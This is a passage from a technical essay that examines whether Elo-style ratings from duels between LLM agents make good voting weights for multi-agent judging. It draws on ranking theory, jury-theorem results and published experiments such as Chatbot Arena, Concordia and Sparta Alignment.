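It is less clear how common cycles are among LLMs. Daynauth and colleagues tested both of their data sets for inconsistent preferences and found no statistically significant inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring for public leaderboards, where the models are mostly general assistants and one is often simply better than another. It is weaker evidence about a group like Sparta Alignment's, where the models are specialists and also act as the judges.

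The order of duels affects ratings even without cycles, because each result changes the expected scores for later duels. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir et al., 2023) raised this problem for LLM ratings and, according to Daynauth and colleagues, found that the order of comparisons could change a ranking drastically. A common remedy is to shuffle the results many times and average the ratings. Daynauth and colleagues tried this on 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, and two separate runs of 10,000 shuffles each still placed two of the models in different positions. Two models that swap places after so much averaging must have almost equal ratings, so the swap is little evidence about how Elo ranks models that really differ, though Daynauth and colleagues treat it as a serious fault in Elo.

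*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo ratings averaged over reshuffled records with a batch fit, using 4,321 results from Chatbot Arena. On a standard measure of prediction where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the averaged ratings scored 0.749 and the batch fit 0.750. So the order of results does little harm to a leaderboard that can reshuffle its records. A group of agents that needs new voting weights after every duel has less opportunity to do this.

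### When the odds don't multiply

Even where agents do form a line, Elo makes a stronger claim about it. A rating gap is 400 times the logarithm of the odds, so adding two gaps means multiplying two sets of odds:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

$p_{AC}$ is the chance that A beats C, and so on. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the favorite in each pairing has odds of four to one. A should then have odds of sixteen to one against C, which means winning 94% of the time.

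Noisy judging can make this impossible. Suppose the judges' verdict is no better than a coin toss in one duel out of five. An agent whose answers are always better will then win only 90% of its duels, so it can't reach 94% however weak its opponent is. The agents can still be ranked from strongest to weakest, but no set of ratings will exactly fit both the close pairs and the distant ones.

That compromise can put the wrong agent first. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five votes. Two voters rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. Counting each vote as a result for every pair gives 15 results:

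| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| C against A | C wins 3–2 |
| C against B | C wins 3–2 |
| A against B | A wins 5–0 |

C beats each of the others head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. But A has seven wins in total, C has six and B has two, and fitting the Elo formula to all 15 results puts A 53 points ahead of C. That gap implies A has a 58% chance of beating C, although C won their pairing 3 to 2.

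C beats both A and B, and A beats B, so this example has no cycle. But A's perfect record against B requires a very large rating gap, while C's narrow win over B requires a small one. Fitting all the results in a batch doesn't solve this, since Lanctot and colleagues already obtained their Elo ratings that way.

Elo isn't obviously wrong here. Against a randomly drawn opponent, A wins 70% of its duels and C wins 60%, so A is the better choice for someone who wants the agent that wins more often in this group, while someone who wants the agent that a majority prefers to each alternative should choose C. A designer who turns ratings into votes has to decide which of these the votes should reward, and using Elo rewards win rate by default.

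The relative ratings of A and C also depend on whether B, a weak agent, is in the group. Without B, C leads A by 70 points, but adding B puts A ahead by 53. The gap moves by 123 points even though A and C's results against each other haven't changed.

### The choice of opponents

The choice of opponents affects how quickly the ratings settle and, when the odds don't multiply, also the values they settle at. In the example above, suppose the chances in each pairing stay the same but A meets B only a third as often as C meets each of them. A and C then end up with equal ratings. C leads if A and B meet less often than that, and A leads if they meet more often. More duels on the same schedule don't change this.

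Both training systems choose opponents partly by rating, so the mix of pairings isn't neutral. Stackelberg Alignment also changes the mix during training, so its ratings may move simply because the models have started to meet different opponents. (An agent that could choose its own opponents could exploit this.)

Liu and colleagues found a case of this kind in the Chatbot Arena data. When two early open LLMs, Koala-13B and Vicuna-7B, faced each other, Koala won ten of their duels and Vicuna won nine. Ordinary Elo ranked Koala higher, while the batch fit ranked Vicuna higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Elo giving too much weight to Koala's many wins over weak models, and they conclude that Vicuna is stronger.

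In their own counts, excluding ties, Vicuna won 24% of its comparisons with stronger models and Koala won 18%. Against weaker models, Koala won 71% and Vicuna won 61%. These results suggest that which model deserves the higher rating depends on the opponents they will face. The samples are too small to settle whether the difference is real, but a single rating couldn't represent it even if it were.

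Another drawback of choosing similar opponents is that some agents never meet. Lanctot and colleagues simulated four-agent contests among 20 agents whose true skill was a single number. After 200 contests, only about 0.1% of the possible pairs had never met when opponents were random, compared with 15% when the system chose opponents of similar skill. Elo ordered the agents about as accurately as Lanctot and colleagues' own method when opponents were random, but less accurately when they were matched by skill.

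### The Concordia rankings

The 2024 Concordia contest shows how much these issues can matter with real LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams built agents for social situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike or agreeing on a pub. All the agents ran on the same LLM, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the instructions and code around it.

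In the first stage, the organisers placed each agent among characters they had written, and ranked the agents by Elo. The top five then played one another and a simple baseline agent in a final. Smith and colleagues also ranked the same results by several other methods. Copeland's method counts how many opponents an agent beats in a majority of comparisons. Ranked Pairs accepts pairwise results one at a time, starting with the clearest majority, and skips any that would complete a cycle. An experimental method treats every repeated run as a separate ballot instead of averaging the runs.

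| Agent | First stage: Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Separate runs | Final: Elo | Final: Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

The eventual winner, cgcal, was fourth by Elo in the first stage. It would not have reached the final if the organisers had picked their five finalists by Ranked Pairs or by counting each run separately. Its Elo rank was also uncertain, since only four points separated third place from fifth (1566, 1564 and 1562).

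Megamind led the first stage but did much worse in the final. Under Copeland's method, it beat all 25 other entries in the first stage, which made it a Condorcet winner, so the choice of ranking method doesn't explain its lead. In the final, it lost to three of the other five finalists. The agents were the same in both stages, but they played with different co-players. According to its designers, megamind picks a personality to counter the opponents it faces, which may work better against the organisers' characters than against other strong entries. Luck may also have played a part, since the contest had a limited number of scenarios.

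The final also contains a real example of the fault that Lanctot and colleagues describe. The six Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is possible only if the agents can be strictly ordered, with no cycles or ties. In that order, megamind beats both super_agent and the baseline, yet Elo ranks it below both, in last place. Smith and colleagues don't break the result down, but heavy losses to the top three would have this effect, just as A's heavy wins over B lifted A above C.

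### Skill that changes between rounds

A chess player may play dozens of games before their strength changes much, so old results remain informative. Sparta Alignment and Stackelberg Alignment retrain every model after each round, and each model keeps the rating from its earlier versions.

When an agent's skill changes suddenly, its rating takes many duels to catch up. For agents of roughly equal rating, each point of rating error changes the expected score by about 0.0014. With a K-factor of 32, the rating of an agent that has suddenly improved therefore closes about 4.6% of the remaining gap per duel, and takes about 15 duels to close half of it. With a K-factor of 10, it takes about 48. In Stackelberg Alignment's group of eight models, each model fights about 16 duels a round. If the system used the chess formula with a K-factor of 32, its ratings would be only about halfway to the right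 level when the next round of training changed the models' skill again.

This makes Stackelberg Alignment's falling K-factor hard to justify by analogy with chess, because training keeps changing the models while K falls. In the GRPO version, according to *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, the system updates the ratings only after each round of training, using scores logged during the round. The new ratings therefore partly reflect earlier versions of the models.

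If training improves every model equally, however, the gaps between them stay the same and the old ratings remain accurate. With DPO, the shared training pairs probably make the models' progress more alike. With GRPO, each model practises on the prompts from its own duels, so there is less reason to expect equal progress. The natural test is whether ratings from one round predict the results of the next round's duels, but neither system's published results include it.

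### Wins that depend on who judges

A checkmate is a win no matter who is watching, but the winner of a duel between agents depends on which answer the judge prefers, and judges may disagree. Liu and colleagues computed separate Elo ratings from the verdicts of individual people in Chatbot Arena and found that the ratings varied from one person to another. A model's rating therefore depends partly on who the judges are.

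When agents judge one another, the panel changes from duel to duel, even if every agent judges consistently. C is on the panel when A faces B, but B takes C's place when A faces C. With ten models, this replaces one of eight judges, but Stackelberg Alignment also used groups of four, where it replaces one of two. Two agents could therefore get different results against equally strong opponents because different judges were available. If the judges' ratings also set their voting weights, the balance of votes can shift as ratings change, even when the panel's members stay the same.

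*am-ELO* deals with differences between judges by estimating an ability for each one. Liu and colleagues write the chance that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ as

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_i - R_j)}}$$

A judge with a large $\theta_k$ nearly always prefers the higher-rated model, one with $\theta_k$ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative value tends to prefer the lower-rated model. The method estimates these abilities and the ratings together. When Liu and colleagues deliberately corrupted some judges' verdicts, *am-ELO* cut the disruption to the ranking to about 30% of its level under Elo.

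The improvement on the real verdicts was small, with a prediction score of 0.758 against 0.749 for Elo. The method also measures how well each judge agrees with an overall ranking that comes from the judges themselves. It can pick out a careless judge among careful ones, but if most judges prefer long answers, it will give a low ability estimate to a judge who doesn't.

### What can be said for Elo

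Elo needs only the two current ratings and the latest result, so a system can update its weights after every duel with almost no computation. It also predicts results between agents that have never met, which methods based on head-to-head records can't do directly. Both properties help a small group that has to keep working while its ratings change.

Elo rankings usually resemble those of other methods. On the Chatbot Arena data, Daynauth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings, and of 0.93 between Elo and a ranking by share of wins. In the first stage of the Concordia contest, megamind came first or second by every method in the table. The methods disagreed mostly about lower-ranked agents, but a system that gives every agent a vote needs those ratings to be right too.

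The best evidence for Elo comes from 2026 tests by Lanctot and colleagues. They simulated eight agents on 50 tasks and gave each ranking method a stream of comparisons, usually drawing the task and the two agents at random. They measured each method's error in finding and ordering the top three agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over 10,000 comparisons. A batch version of Elo had an error of 0.009, against 0.012 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, 0.018 for Copeland's method and 0.020 for Ranked Pairs. When they made the tasks disagree more about which agents were best, Elo's error rose to 0.050 but was still lower than those of the other three methods.

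On the Atari data, Soft Condorcet Optimization did better, with an error of 0.019 against 0.033 for batch Elo and 0.037 for ordinary Elo. The data had no true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the ranking that disagreed least with the separate games. This gave Soft Condorcet Optimization an advantage, because it is designed to find almost exactly that ranking. Elo also had an advantage, because it works best when opponents are random, as they were in this test. Neither Sparta Alignment nor Stackelberg Alignment chooses opponents entirely at random.

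### What the alternatives repair, and what they cost

For a group of ten agents, a batch Bradley–Terry fit takes very little computing. It removes the effect of duel order, but cycles, odds that don't multiply and uneven pairings still cause the same problems. A fit to the whole record also gives first-round duels as much weight as last-round ones, even though retraining has changed the models. Fitting only the current round avoids this but leaves about 200 duels per model in Sparta Alignment and only about 16 in Stackelberg Alignment's group of eight.

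Separate ratings for each kind of task remove the cycle among coding, medicine and law, because within each subject the best agent always wins. They also stop the mix of prompts from affecting the ratings. Aragora already rates agents this way. But each rating is then based on fewer duels. If Stackelberg Alignment divided its prompts into five subjects, each of those eight models would have about three duels per subject in a round, far too few for a usable rating. The system would also need a reliable way to decide which subject a prompt belongs to.

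Voting methods such as Copeland's and Ranked Pairs put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. So does Soft Condorcet Optimization, as long as it finds its best solution. The method that Lanctot and colleagues propose looks for ratings that put as few results as possible in the wrong order. In their five-vote example, the order C, A, B contradicts four of the 15 results, while A, C, B contradicts five. To make this something a computer can improve in small steps, they charge each result in which $a$ beat $b$ a penalty of

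$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two ratings and $\tau$ sets how sharp the penalty is. The penalty never exceeds 1, however badly the ratings predicted the result. Under a Bradley–Terry fit, the penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing with the confidence of the prediction, which is why A's five wins over B have so much influence there.

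The search can get stuck short of the best solution, but in the paper's tests on nearly 12,700 sets of votes, it usually put the Condorcet winner first, and did so at least 92% of the time in every size group up to 500 candidates. The gain over Elo can be slight. On records of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, the best version misordered an average of 8.05 of the 21 pairs of players in each new game, compared with 8.34 for Elo.

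Methods based on game theory deal with cycles more directly. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses agents and the other chooses tasks. It rates each agent by how it does against the second player's best choice of tasks. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings, which would be useful in a group where several agents run on the same model. But in the 2026 simulations by Lanctot and colleagues, Nash averaging had an error of 0.124, compared with 0.009 for Elo, because it concentrated on the tasks that agents did worst on and ignored most of the others.

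None of these methods was designed to produce voting weights, and some produce numbers that would make poor ones. Soft Condorcet Optimization gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating the scale allows, which was 100 in most of the tests, whether it beats the others by one vote or by a thousand. Only the order of the method's ratings is meaningful. Copeland's method gave the Concordia finalists scores from 5 down to 0, and using these as weights would leave the last agent with no vote. So a designer who replaces Elo to get a better ranking still has to decide how much more weight the first agent's vote should have than the second's.

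## Whether winning duels shows that an agent judges well

The argument for rating-weighted votes has four steps: an agent that wins duels is good at answering, agents that are good at answering are also good at judging, a group decides better when its better judges count for more, and the system can work out from the ratings how much more they should count. If any one of these is false, the weights may be useless. For example, a group could have accurate ratings and gain nothing from them because the agents that answer best judge no better than the rest.

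### Do duels pick out the agents that answer well?

Jiang and colleagues checked this for Sparta Alignment. For each task, they computed the Pearson correlation between the ten models' average ratings and their average test performance during training. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none. The average over all tasks was 0.21, which they treat as empirical support for the rating system.

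A correlation of 0.21 between rating and performance is weak evidence that an agent that wins duels judges well. Differences in rating account for about 4% of the variation in performance. If both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two models performs better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ten models are also too few to establish much. If there were no real relation, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for a single task runs from about −0.48 to 0.74. Averaging over 12 tasks would narrow it to roughly 0 to 0.4 if the tasks were independent, but the same ten models started on every task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

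The figure may also understate how well duels can sort agents. The ten models have the same base and the same training pairs, so they don't differ much in skill, and some of the tests are short. On 132 questions, a model that gets 69% right has a standard error of four percentage points, enough to hide a real difference between two similar models. The ratings might do better in a group with larger differences in skill.

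A model can raise its rating by defending a wrong answer at greater length, which may be another reason for the weak link. In one duel that Jiang and colleagues print, two models answered a medical exam question about which condition an exclusively breast-fed newborn is most likely to develop without supplements. Both chose anaemia from lack of iron, and the judges preferred the answer with the longer explanation. Jiang and colleagues label the winning answer "more accurate", but the right answer is almost certainly rickets, because a baby born at term has enough iron for several months, while breast milk contains little vitamin D.

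### Do agents that answer well also judge well?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how well LLMs answer questions with how well they judge answers. Eleven LLMs answered 100 questions from each of 21 sets, on subjects ranging from school mathematics to creative writing. They then judged whether answers by three generally weaker models were correct. Models that answered better usually judged better too.

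Lin and colleagues also tested, question by question, whether each judge did better on questions it could answer itself, controlling for whether the answer it was judging was correct. Across 11 judges and three representative sets of questions, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They conclude that strong answerers are not necessarily reliable judges.

The comparison between models matters more for voting weights, because an agent keeps its weight from one question to the next. It is enough that agents that answer more accurately also judge more accurately on average. That can be true even if knowing the answer to a particular question helps an agent only a little in judging it.

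The judges' most common fault was leniency. On average, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. Leniency didn't decrease with model size. Mistral Large 2 was the most lenient, and Llama 3.1 405B was more lenient than Gemma 3 4B, which is about a hundredth of its size. In a duel, leniency partly cancels out because it raises both scores. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer as readily as a right one doesn't help the group choose between them. Lin and colleagues had their judges mark one answer at a time, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem would remain in a duel.

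*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) offers more favourable evidence. It ranks LLMs by how well they judge other models' answers. Combined with a test of instruction following that uses no LLM judges, this ranking correlated at 0.94 with the Chatbot Arena ranking across 23 LLMs. Some of that agreement comes from the instruction-following test, so 0.94 overstates what judging alone can predict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also finds that models that solve problems more accurately are generally more accurate at checking solutions.

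Safety judgments are an exception. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that neither an LLM's general ability nor the safety of its own behaviour consistently predicted how accurately it judged safety across three datasets. The best judge in one language was not always the best in another. A rating from duels on general prompts would therefore be a poor basis for choosing safety judges.

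So the evidence that models that answer better also judge better is fairly strong for general tasks when the models differ a lot. Lin and colleagues tested judges ranging from 4 billion to 405 billion parameters. Sparta Alignment's ten models are far more alike, and none of these studies shows that small differences in answering skill within such a group predict differences in judging skill.

Even if answering well and judging well were strongly linked, Sparta's ratings would be a poor guide to judging. Suppose the two had a correlation of 0.8 within the group, and ratings were related to judging only through answering. Ratings have a correlation of 0.21 with answering, so their correlation with judging would be 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17. Ratings and judging could also be connected more directly, for example if the same model both writes and prefers long answers, but that wouldn't make it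 a better judge.

Lin and colleagues also tested a way to bring the two skills closer together, in which the judge first answers the question itself and then uses that answer as a reference. The correlation on single questions rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. A system with rating-weighted votes could easily adopt this method. But a judge with a wrong reference may reject a right answer, and on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly.

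### When better judges should count for more

Suppose, then, that the system does know how accurate each judge is. The best weights for a choice between two options follow from a theorem that Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, helped to establish. If the judges make their errors independently and the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, a judge that is right with probability $p$ should have a weight proportional to

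$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A vote for A from a judge with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds that A is right by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can give each vote a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, add up the weights on each side, and choose the side with the larger total.

Under the formula, a judge that only guesses gets a weight of zero. A judge that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because its vote for A is evidence for B. A judge's weight does not depend on who else is in the group, but its power does, since the same weight may decide every vote in one group and none in another.

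Take three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Under a simple majority, the group is right in the following cases:

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The best judge and one other | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
| Only the two weaker judges | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| Total | 0.792 |

The majority is right 79% of the time, while the best judge alone is right 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the best weights are 2.20 for the best judge and 0.41 for each of the other two. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best judge decides every vote, and the group does as well as it can. When both of the others disagree with the best judge, the odds are four to one that the best judge is right.

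If each judge's vote counts in proportion to its rating, say 1200, 1000 and 1000, the two weaker judges have 2000 between them and outvote the best judge whenever they agree. The same happens under a simple majority, so the ratings change nothing and the group stays at 79%.

Good weights can share the decision among several judges. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone, but the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In that vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, the three weaker members break the tie, which improves the result.

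Equal votes can also be the best rule. In another of their examples, the accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the group should follow its best member. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, a simple majority becomes best and is right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the best member. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers the general case. For an odd number of judges, equal votes are best when even a bare majority made up of the least accurate judges outweighs the rest. With three judges at 60% and two better ones, that remains true until the better two reach about 65%. In a group of near-equals like Sparta Alignment's, better judges may deserve more weight in principle, but giving it to them may not change the result of any vote.

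The judges in Sparta Alignment give scores, not votes. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the theorem to other kinds of input, such as degrees of belief. The strength of the evidence from a judge's input depends on how much more probable that input is if A is right than if B is right. A large score gap may well be stronger evidence than a small one, but using a weighted mean assumes that a point means the same from every judge. If one judge typically separates two answers by four points and another by one, the first has four times the influence at equal ratings, and a 20% difference in rating does little to change that.

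### Turning ratings into weights

The theorem requires each judge's accuracy, but an Elo system has only their ratings. If it uses the ratings directly as weights, the starting point of the scale matters again. Ratings of 1200 and 1000 give a weight ratio of 1.2, and subtracting 900 from both raises it to 3 without changing Elo's predictions. After the subtraction, the group of three has weights of 300, 100 and 100, so its best judge outvotes the other two and the group's accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, even though no judge has become more accurate.

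An exponential conversion avoids this. If an agent rated $R$ gets the weight $10^{R/400}$, its strength in the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every rating multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratios don't change. The table compares the weights from the two conversions with the log-odds weights for three judges, one rated 1200 with accuracy 0.9 and two rated 1000 with accuracy 0.6.

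| Weight | Ratio on the original scale | Ratio after subtracting 900 | Group accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating itself | 1.2 | 3.0 | 79%, then 90% |
| Exponential of the rating | 3.2 | 3.2 | 90%, 90% |
| Log-odds of the accuracy | 5.4 | 5.4 | 90%, 90% |

The exponential conversion looks like the safer choice, but it has the wrong shape. It makes weights proportional to odds, while the theorem makes them proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a judge's accuracy rises with its rating along the same kind of curve that Elo uses for wins:

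$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_0 - R)/c}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the rating at which a judge only guesses, and $c$ sets how quickly accuracy improves with rating. The log-odds of $p$ are proportional to $R - R_0$, so a linear weight is right if it is zero at $R_0$. In the example, $R_0$ is about 955, which gives weights of 245 and 45.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for LLMs. It gives each model an ability parameter on a log-odds scale, proves that this ability is the best weight under its assumptions, and notes the connection with the Bradley–Terry model. But the ability parameter describes how often a model is right, whereas a rating describes how often it beats other models. Duels reveal only the gaps between ratings, so they can't show where $R_0$ lies. Finding it requires testing how well the agents judge questions with known answers.

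Sparta Alignment also cuts the weights of low-ranked judges, based only on the order of the ratings. From the second round on, Jiang and colleagues permanently reduce the weight of one more low-ranked judge each round. They multiply the first judge's weight by 0, the next judge's by 0.1, and so on up to 0.6 in the eighth round. By then, seven of the ten judges have reduced weights, and if the ratings are close together, the other three hold about 59% of the total weight.

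This rule depends only on rank, so it works the same wherever the rating scale starts. It is also much harsher than a small difference in rating would justify. The model in last place after the first round loses its vote for the rest of training, even if later training makes it one of the best. Sparta's ablation supported keeping the rule, but it didn't measure how accurate the votes were.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

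The theorem also assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. LLMs that share a base model or training data may well violate this assumption. In the extreme case, several judges always vote alike, and a weighted vote counts one opinion several times.

Suppose one judge has an accuracy of 0.8 and three others have 0.7. The log-odds weights are 1.39 for the first and 0.85 for each of the others. If their errors are independent, the weighted vote is right 85% of the time. If the three weaker judges always agree with one another, their combined weight is 2.54, so they outvote the best judge whenever it disagrees. The group is then right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. This happens even though each weight is correct for its judge's accuracy and no judge is dishonest.

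Agents that run on the same model, and so tend to make the same errors, form a clone group. Shapley and Grofman suggest a remedy that would suit such groups. They put voters whose errors are correlated into a bloc, find the best rule inside each bloc, and weight the bloc by the log-odds of its accuracy. In the example, the three judges become one voter with a weight of 0.85, and the group follows the judge whose weight is 1.39.

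Giving each voter an individual weight doesn't always produce the most accurate group decision. Suppose nine voters are split into three districts of three. In each district, one unidentified voter is certain to be wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the districts raises this to 90.5%, which no set of individual weights can match.

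Such errors are a serious concern for Sparta Alignment because its models share a base model and training pairs. Jiang and colleagues found that the ten models' answers grew more alike during training on everyday instructions, with the average distance in meaning falling from 0.178 to 0.142. They measured the models' writing, not their judging, but judges that have learned from the same verdicts are likely to share more preferences too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that checking helps less as the checker's own solutions become more similar to those of the model it checks.

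Ai and colleagues studied weighted votes among LLMs more recently. Their basic method, Optimal Weight, extends the log-odds formula to questions with more than two options. With $K$ options, the weight is $\log\big((K-1)\,p/(1-p)\big)$, so a model that only guesses still gets zero. The basic proof assumes independent errors. An extension allows for one kind of dependence, where questions vary in difficulty and all the models tend to do well on easy ones and badly on hard ones.

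The extension still assumes that models err independently on any single question. Two models that have learned the same false fact will both choose the same wrong option, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Ai and colleagues tested it by selecting exam questions on which at least two of four models chose the same wrong answer. The weighted vote was right on 25% of these, considerably better than the simple majority's 17%, but still wrong on three-quarters of them.

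### Whether rough weights are better than none

A defender of rating-weighted votes can accept most of this and reply that the weights don't have to be exact. Equal votes are also a choice of weights, and they are wrong whenever some judges are better than others. A rough estimate of who judges better might still improve on equal votes.

The theorem gives this reply some support, because many sets of weights lead to the same decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the ideal weight of each strong member is 5.4 times that of each weak one, but any ratio above 1.5 produces the same winner in every possible vote. A system could therefore badly misjudge how much better the strong members are without changing any decision. Ratings of 1200 and 1000 would still not meet that threshold, since their ratio is only 1.2.

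Ai and colleagues provide evidence from real models. They had no known answers to work from, so they estimated accuracies from how often the models agreed with one another. One version finds the accuracies that best explain the pattern of agreement. Another forms a provisional group answer and measures how often each model matches it. Both sets of weights are therefore rough. With four strong models, they gave these results:

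| Test | Simple majority | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (choosing the preferred of two answers) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (predicting who will leave a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a simple majority are between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three tests, the first version beat the majority in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the largest gain by any of the paper's methods was 14 points. This is good evidence that rough weights can help, especially when some voters are much weaker than others. UltraFeedback is particularly relevant because a judge in a duel also chooses between two answers.

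However, these weights came from the models' votes on the same task, not from their success at a different one. The results support weighting judges by an estimate of how well they judge, but don't show that a rating from duels is such an estimate. Estimating accuracy from agreement also makes judges that share errors look more accurate than they are, because they agree often.

Another of their results points towards equal votes. When Ai and colleagues used all eight models, including the weaker one from each family, the weighted vote scored 72.4% on UltraFeedback, 88.6% on MMLU and 85.1% on ARMMAN, all lower than with the four strong models. With ideal weights, extra voters can never reduce accuracy, because the group could give them a weight of zero. So either the estimated accuracies were wrong or the models' errors were not independent, and quite possibly both. On two of the three tests,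 a simple majority of the four strong models did better than a weighted vote of all eight. Leaving out weak judges may therefore be about as useful as weighting them, though the group still has to know which ones are weak.

Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters. The preset qualities of Khan's three mock agents, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, can be treated as judging accuracies with independent errors. The top agent then gets 36% of the total weight if the final ratings are used directly, 55% under the exponential conversion and just over 50% under the log-odds formula. Using the ratings directly therefore amounts to a simple majority vote, while the other two methods let the top agent decide alone. A simple majority would be right 84.9% of the time and the top agent 85.0%. Shapley and Grofman similarly note that a simple majority may be close to the best rule in large groups.

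Rough weights can do harm if they favour the wrong judge. In the earlier group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, giving the highest-rated judge enough weight to decide every vote raises accuracy from 79% to 90% if that judge is the best one, but lowers it to 60% if not. The ratings must pick out the best judge at least 64% of the time for this to beat equal votes. A correlation of 0.21 is too low, because it puts two models in the right order only about 57% of the time, and finding the best of three is harder. Milder weights reduce both the possible harm and the possible gain, and with weights of 1200 to 1000 both disappear.

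A system could test its judges directly instead of relying on duels. It would give them pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, record how often each judge prefers the right one, and weight each judge by the log-odds of that accuracy. This takes many known answers. After 100 pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 0.6 could easily score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, giving it a weight between zero and about twice the correct value. The test also works only for questions with known answers, so it helps less with the open-ended prompts on which Sparta Alignment reports its largest gains.

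## When high ratings reinforce themselves

A rating is self-reinforcing when being high makes it more likely to rise further, even without any gain in the agent's skill. An error in such a rating can grow, and so can the voting weight that depends on it. A rating can also rise for good reasons, either because the agent has improved or because bad luck in its first duels had left its rating too low.

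A rating reinforces itself if an agent's lead over an equally skilled agent tends to grow. Under Elo's rule, a lead of 100 points between two such agents tends to shrink, because the leader wins half of the duels between them while the ratings predict 64%. If a scheme keeps the lead the same on average, early luck has a lasting effect on the votes.

In systems that turn duels into votes, high ratings can reinforce themselves through the update formula, the judges' tastes, rules that make a rank permanent, and training on the winners' answers, even if no agent tries to cheat.

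### An update formula that never turns against the favourite

In Sparta Alignment's formula, the size of a rating change depends partly on $|\Phi(z_i) - \Phi(z_j)|$, the difference between the two models' predicted chances of winning. The two z-values are equal and opposite, because each is the same rating gap seen from one side. Since $\Phi(-z) = 1 - \Phi(z)$, the term reduces to

$$|2\Phi(z) - 1|$$

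This measures how lopsided the forecast was, regardless of which model it favoured. In the earlier duel between models rated 110 and 100, it is 0.84 whether the favourite or the underdog wins. With the same forecast, Elo's rule would give the favourite 0.08K for a win and the underdog 0.92K.

The drift follows directly. Let $m$ be the average amount by which the judges score model $i$ above its opponent. If the other terms stay fixed, the average change in its rating per duel is

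$$\kappa\, m \,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\big(|2\Phi(z) - 1|,\ \epsilon\big)$$

Everything here except $m$ is positive, so the drift always has the same sign as $m$. A favourite that scores higher on average drifts upward however large its lead. Suppose model A scores 0.2 points above model B on average and wins 55% of their duels. Both models have a $\sigma$ of 5, and $\kappa$ is 1.

| A's lead in rating points | A's average change under Sparta's formula | A's average change under Elo's rule, same forecast |
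|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | +0.05K |
| 5 | +0.10 | −0.21K |
| 10 | +0.17 | −0.37K |
| 20 | +0.20 | −0.45K |

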